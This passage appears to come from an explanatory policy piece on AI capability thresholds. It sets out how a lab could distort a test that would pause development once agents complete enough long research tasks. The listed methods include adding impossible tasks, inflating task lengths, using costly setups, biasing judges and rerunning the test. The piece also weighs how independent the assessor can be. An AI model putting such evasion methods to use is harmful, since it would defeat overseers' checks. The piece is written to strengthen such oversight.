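The lab could also fill its research plan with impossible tasks. If 30 of the 100 were impossible, an agent could complete 41 of the other 70, or 59 percent, without triggering the pause. Researchers might also stop planning work that agents already do well, which would leave only hard tasks to draw from. Freezing the list of planned work in advance and having people attempt a sample of it would help with both problems.

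Task length is just as easy to distort. If the supposed 40-hour tasks really took 80 hours, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete only about 36 of them. Splitting projects into two-day pieces would make them easier, but could leave too few tasks in the permitted range for a test.

To exceed the cost limit, a lab could run its agent with needlessly expensive software or raise the public price of its own model, so the assessor should choose the cheapest set-up that works. Expert judges could lower the success rate by rejecting sound work over style, especially if the lab wrote their instructions. A confidence level means little if the lab can repeat the test until its agent scores 41 or less.

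The assessor's independence is the hardest part to protect. When METR carried out its assessment at Anthropic, it controlled its own conclusions, but the company could refuse individual requests for data. Bot Mutiny reports that one METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government assessor with a legal right to the data would not depend on a lab's goodwill, but would have to compete with the labs to hire the few people who can judge the work.
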